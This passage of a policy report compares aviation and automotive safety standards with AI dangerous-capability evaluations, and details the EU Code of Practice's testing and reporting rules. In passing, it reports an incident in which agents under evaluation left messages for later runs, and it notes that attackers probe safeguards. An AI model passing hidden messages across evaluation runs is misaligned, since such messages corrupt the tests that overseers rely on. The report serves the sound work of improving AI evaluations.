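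| Criterion | DO-178C requires it at | ISO 26262 highly recommends it at | IEC 61508 highly recommends it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | A, B | 2, 3, 4 |
| Branch or decision coverage | A, B | B, C, D | 3, 4 |
| MC/DC | A | D | 4 |

The criteria in ISO 26262 are "highly recommended", although *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) describes them as mandatory. Developers can use another method if they justify it.

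These standards mainly address systems that break or depart from their specification. But a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when its radar and code work as designed. For example, it might misidentify a metal sign above the road as a stopped lorry and trigger the emergency brake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developers improve the design and test the result. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long test drives, and add each one they find to the known group. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. One way to support that argument is to set a target rate and drive far enough to test it. By the rule of three, showing that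 false emergency braking happens less than once per 100,000 kilometres requires driving about 300,000 kilometres without an occurrence.

Evaluators could use the same four groups, but they cannot sample future attackers the way carmakers sample road conditions with test drives. A test car on public roads meets roughly the conditions that customers will meet, including some that nobody thought of. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but it excludes deliberate abuse, the focus of most dangerous capability evaluations.

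UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. Developers have to write a safety case, but the standard sets no pass mark for performance. It lists many hazards and mistakes, and developers have to respond to those that apply to their product. They also choose indicators that would show, once the product is in use, that an assumption in the safety case was false. An independent assessor reviews the case.

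AI developers could adopt both of these practices. A shared list of evaluators' mistakes could include letting agents leave messages for later runs, a problem AISI discovered only after an incident. The list would always be incomplete, but developers would not each have to rediscover the mistakes on it. If a clean result depended on attackers using no more than 10 million tokens on a task, the developer could monitor how many users use more.

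### Standards for machine learning

Aircraft and car makers also use neural networks, but the older coverage rules do not work for these networks. Aircraft testers have a procedure for each kind of code line that tests do not reach, but nobody has an equivalent procedure for neurons.

Guidance for machine learning therefore concentrates on data and operating conditions. In 2024, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, issued the second version of its guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions completely enough. For a camera that finds runways, the conditions might include altitude, approach angle, visibility and time of day. EASA also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways to meet its requirements for "learning assurance",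 which suggests that the guidance alone left much about how to comply unspecified.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl propose a way to measure test coverage for inputs as complex as images. An algorithm compresses each image into a few numbers, and the tester divides the range of each number into sections. Each combination of sections is a cell, so two numbers with ten sections each give 100 cells. Coverage is the share of cells that the tests reach. This measure does not depend on the network being tested, and the tester can generate an image from an empty cell to see what kind of input the tests missed. But the algorithm learns from an existing set of images, so it can have the same gaps as that set.

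The aviation industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, has taken years to write. It is the work of a joint committee that two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, created in 2019. EUROCAE originally planned to publish it by the end of 2025. EUROCAE (2025) opened the draft for public comment that August, but slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give a new target of June 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in June 2027, with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers use reinforcement learning extensively to train language models, so the main standard would probably fit those models poorly.

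In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to car components that use AI. Developers set safety requirements for the component and its data, including how well the data must represent driving conditions, then argue that their evidence is sufficient. The specification has no universal coverage target comparable to full MC/DC at level A.

### The EU code and its legal status

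The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a standard for dangerous capability evaluations. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the code gives companies no presumption of conformity, so they cannot count on being treated as compliant.

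The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions.

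The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has few people to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

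### What the EU code requires of evaluations

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the detailed rules. Companies that sign the code have to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for others. The text lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of risk, one more of each than Prandi and colleagues count. For every risk they identify, companies develop scenarios and test the model with "at least state-of-the-art" methods.

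The main requirements for the tests are:

- **Breadth:** an "appropriate" number of scenarios, and open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.
- **Elicitation:** at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would have, and tools like those the model will have in normal use.
- **Rigour:** results that are accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. Large samples and repeated runs under different conditions are among the suggested ways to show this.
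- **Resources:** enough computing power, staff and time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- **Outside testing:** qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find any after an early search.

Open-ended testing serves a similar purpose to the search for unintended functions in aircraft software, but testers have no list of unreached lines to guide them. The code of practice sets no minimum number of scenarios. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a company with three scenarios and one with thirty could both claim to comply. A fixed minimum may not have been a workable alternative, since it would encourage companies to split one scenario into several.

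The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Outside evaluators should also get adequate time. SecureBio had at most 15 working days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its report. This shows how little time an outside evaluator may have to look for something unexpected, but it does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and other teams also tested the model.

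Companies that sign the code have to make some inability arguments. For each of the four named risks, they must define measurable levels based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Even a developer that already treats its model as dangerous therefore has to claim that the model falls below some higher level, and to allow a safety margin for under-elicitation.

The code's reporting rules would help a reviewer check such a claim. The company sends the AI Office a report with its evaluation results, its elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report also states the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would fail, much as developers do with UL 4600's indicators. An increase in computing budget can require an updated report. The company publishes only a summary, and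 only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

A company can skip some of this work if its model is similar to one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher, within a small margin, on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. This comparison could miss an increase in ability if the benchmarks have stopped registering progress, as HealthBench seems to have done. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the company know of no differences between the models that would materially increase the risk.

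Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation rules with what eight developers had reported by November 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had described flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some weapons tests. These details help a reader judge how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities in each test, but not whether they tested enough different things.

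Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act itself directs attention to too few hazards, because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their examples of what it overlooks include harm from interactions between many AI agents. An evaluator could test models one at a time for every capability on the code's list and still miss such harm.

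American and British guidance does not define adequate breadth either. In its January 2025 draft guidelines on misuse, NIST advises developers to list possible threat actors and the harms they might cause, but does not specify how many are enough. The advice from Britain's AISI to publish scores at different computing budgets concerns the depth of each test.

### A comparison with aircraft software

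Six features of the aviation approach help evaluators decide what they could adopt.

| Feature | Aircraft software | Capability evaluations | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite specification | A list of required functions | Lists of dangerous abilities, but none of everything the model can do | None |
| Bounded operating domain | Known equipment and flight conditions | Limits on users, tools and computing, if the developer hosts the model | Partial; none once the weights are public |
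| Traceable link from hazard to test | Links from hazards to requirements, code and tests | Some tasks linked to recorded attack stages | Could be built |
| Rigour graded by severity | More evidence where failure would be worse | Thresholds mainly determine safeguards | Could be built |
| Independent review | Separate checkers, and a regulator's approval before use | Outside testers, usually by invitation | Partial |
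| Measurable stopping rule | Every requirement tested, and the coverage for that level achieved or explained | Rules for numbers of trials and for elicitation, but not for breadth | Partial |

The lack of a specification is the hardest problem. A threshold such as CB-2 resembles an aircraft requirement that something must never happen. For example, an engine's thrust reverser, which slows the aircraft after landing, must not deploy in flight. Engineers fit locks and design the controls so that a single fault cannot deploy it, rather than relying on test flights in which it stayed closed. The closest AI equivalents of these measures are restricted access, filters and the removal of dangerous training data. Evaluators then have to test whether these measures work. That is a narrower question than whether the model lacks the ability, but attackers will also look for ways around the measures.

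A traceable link would be much easier to build. The developer could number every scenario and its steps, then record which tasks test each step and with what result. A reviewer could then find steps that no task tests and tasks that belong to no scenario. Google DeepMind's 50 cyber tasks, based on recorded attack chains, are close to this. For secret scenarios, the developer could publish the scenario and step numbers with the results, but leave out the descriptions.

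Developers could also test more rigorously for scenarios that would do more harm. Before seeing any results, they would have to decide how bad each scenario could be, as aircraft engineers do. A scenario that could kill thousands might require two independent red teams, further training of the model, and a check that the methods detect the ability in models known to have it. For a costly but recoverable attack, one team with ordinary tools might be enough. The EU code already makes scrutiny proportionate to risk, but it does not define grades of testing.

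Independent review is further developed, but outside evaluators have less power than aviation regulators. At level A, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to verify 30 of its 71 objectives, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without the regulator's approval. Under the EU code, the AI Office normally receives the company's report by the time the model goes on sale. The office can intervene later, but it cannot recall every copy of a model if the company has published the weights.

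### Whether aviation is a good guide

Feakins and colleagues are among those who think AI developers should learn from established safety engineering. Aviation is a useful example because it also faces failures too rare to measure. Aviation software developers use coverage to find gaps, and they have to explain each gap before they finish. Even full coverage is not treated as proof that the software is safe. An evaluator who had to explain every untested step in a pathway would probably notice some omissions that an overall score hides.

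It is doubtful how much of aviation's approach would carry over to capability evaluations. Evaluators have no lines of code to compare with their list of hazards, so covering the whole list would give less assurance than it does in aviation, though readers might assume it gives as much. Aircraft software also does not usually face people who study its tests to find what they left out.

Another difficulty is that standards can take years to write. The aviation committee for machine learning began work in 2019, and its main standard was still a draft in August 2025. Developers now release new models every few months. A detailed standard for capability tests could be out of date before publication, and developers might keep running saturated tests because the standard required them. The pump example also shows how a fixed criterion can lead people to satisfy the rule without testing what matters.

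Coverage rules alone don't explain aviation's safety record. Aviation also relies on backup systems, trained pilots and investigators who study every serious accident, and copying only the coverage rules would leave these out.

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are better models than DO-178C for most capability evaluations because both assume that developers have not thought of everything. Evaluators could still adapt DO-178C's procedure for code that tests don't reach. When a model shows a dangerous ability that the tests missed, whether in use or in a later evaluation, the developer would determine whether the cause was a missing test, a missing scenario or an ability nobody had imagined, then look for similar gaps elsewhere in the suite. Developers could start doing this without setting a fixed coverage percentage or waiting for a committee to agree on a standard.
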